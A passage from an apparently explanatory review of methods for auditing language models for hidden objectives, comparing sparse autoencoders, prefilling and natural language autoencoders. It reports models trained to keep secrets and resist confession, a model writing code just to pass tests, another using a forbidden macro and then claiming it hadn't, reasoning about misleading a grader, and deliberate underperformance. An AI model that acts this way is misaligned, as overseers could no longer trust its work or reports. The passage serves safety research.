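A game with human teams can't measure the value of one tool very precisely, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. AI agents can repeat the audit many times with different tools. In an earlier experiment that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may thus have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating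 text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an autoencoder trained only on general text. The autoencoder did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agents had. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but these latents didn't lead the agents to the idea that connected the habits, reward-model bias. Agents that could search the model's original training text often found the Oxford documents almost at once with the query "reward model".

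This result limits Peng and colleagues' argument. An auditor can use a dictionary to find a concept they hadn't thought of, but only if the concept was common enough in the dictionary's training data to get a latent.

### Secrets, and the case for simply asking

A simpler objection from critics of interpretability is that an auditor may learn as much by questioning the model cleverly. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its activations or weights.

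*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret. One gave hints about a word it would never say. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but refused to reveal it. The last gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as auditor and guessed the secret.

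The auditor couldn't read every active latent, so the researchers ranked them by

score = average activity × log(1 / how often the latent is active in general)

Suppose a latent for punctuation has an average activity of 4 and is active on 10 per cent of tokens, while a latent for women's health has an average activity of 2 and is active on 0.01 per cent. The punctuation latent scores 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 and the women's health latent scores 2 × 9.2 = 18.4, so the rarer latent ranks higher despite its lower average activity.

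Information from latents usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same information taken from the original models, before they were trained on their secrets, helped little or not at all. But a black-box method called prefilling worked better. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefilling methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. All methods did badly when the auditor asked the word-game model for its secret directly.

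The white-box methods have a weakness here because a model can refuse a direct question while its activations contain little about the secret for a latent to detect. In an earlier draft, these methods looked much better on the word game because the researchers had trained the models on little besides the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it in the activations. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed much of this advantage.

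*AuditBench* is a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another language model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Similar tools reached 51.6 per cent by prefilling answers and 53.2 per cent by having the target write the *user's* next message. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

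Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, which is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. However, two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

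In another case the latents were informative, but the agent didn't use them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

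The dictionary may also have been a poor choice for this job. Goodfire trained it on the ordinary Llama model, and the dictionaries in the tests on quirky models have the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues used what appears to be the same dictionary and found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest that some labels are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features before release, and those are the features an auditor would most want to see.

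These results are good evidence that auditors should try black-box methods first, but they don't show that such methods will be enough. Prefilling works when auditors can still trick a model into confessing. The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

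### Descriptions in plain English

In 2026, Anthropic began to use natural language autoencoders in its audits of new models before release. These replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. One language model receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

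The error has the same form as in a sparse autoencoder, but the code is text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that there is therefore no separate vocabulary to label afterwards. A description can also combine ideas, as in "the user is really a Russian speaker", while latents for "user" and "Russian" would leave the reader to infer how they are connected.

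The formula does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started both from copies of the model under study and first trained them on summaries of ordinary text. They also penalised the describing model for drifting too far from its starting point. After training, the second model could recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance from the descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the information apparently lay in their meaning rather than in a private code.

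An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a non-native speaker of that language, often well before the text contained any plausible clue. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

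In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a programming shortcut) after being told not to, and added a line saying it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the method again revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

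The auditors still used latents to check the descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool that the auditors had rigged to return the wrong answer, 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The auditors confirmed this by tracing the computation through sparse-autoencoder latents. A latent for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem.

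Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They described 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Of 50 transcripts from real programming work, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measure isn't a reliable count, however. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

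In the rerun of the auditing game, natural language autoencoders helped agents identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, sometimes by naming the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder couldn't help them do this without the data. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its describing model began as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the invented documents, but an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

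The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Auditors can check such details against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking the same way. They trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions add anything to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so having a stronger model read the text can replace some of the work of describing activations, but auditors of the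 most capable model have no stronger model to use.

The method also has limits. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They also found that long training can make descriptions less useful for some purposes even as the reconstructions improve, which is a known problem with sparse autoencoders too.

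### Listing every feature

The most ambitious use of a dictionary would be to prove that a dangerous behaviour such as deception is absent, a hope known as enumerative safety. This would require a complete list of the model's features, whereas a single informative latent may be enough to find a hidden goal.

Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding every feature would take far more computing power than training the model, and that capturing a concept which appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since a model's parameter count limits how many features it can hold. But an incomplete list could mislead. In the auditing game, someone who read every label in the autoencoder might have noticed an interest in chocolate and still missed the objective behind it.

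The labels would have to be almost perfect as well. If a dictionary has 10 million latents and 99.9 per cent of the labels are right, 10,000 are wrong, and the feature that matters could have one of those wrong labels.

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would not show that a model is safe, because safe models contain dangerous features too. The toxic persona latent was already present in GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, and a model that can follow a novel presumably has to represent villains and lies. Researchers would therefore have to show that the model never acts on such features in the wrong circumstances, which requires understanding how its circuits behave on all the inputs it might receive.

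A more modest plan is to monitor known dangerous latents during training. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system of this kind. It could give developers a reason to investigate before any bad behaviour appears, but it could miss a danger that has no latent in the dictionary.
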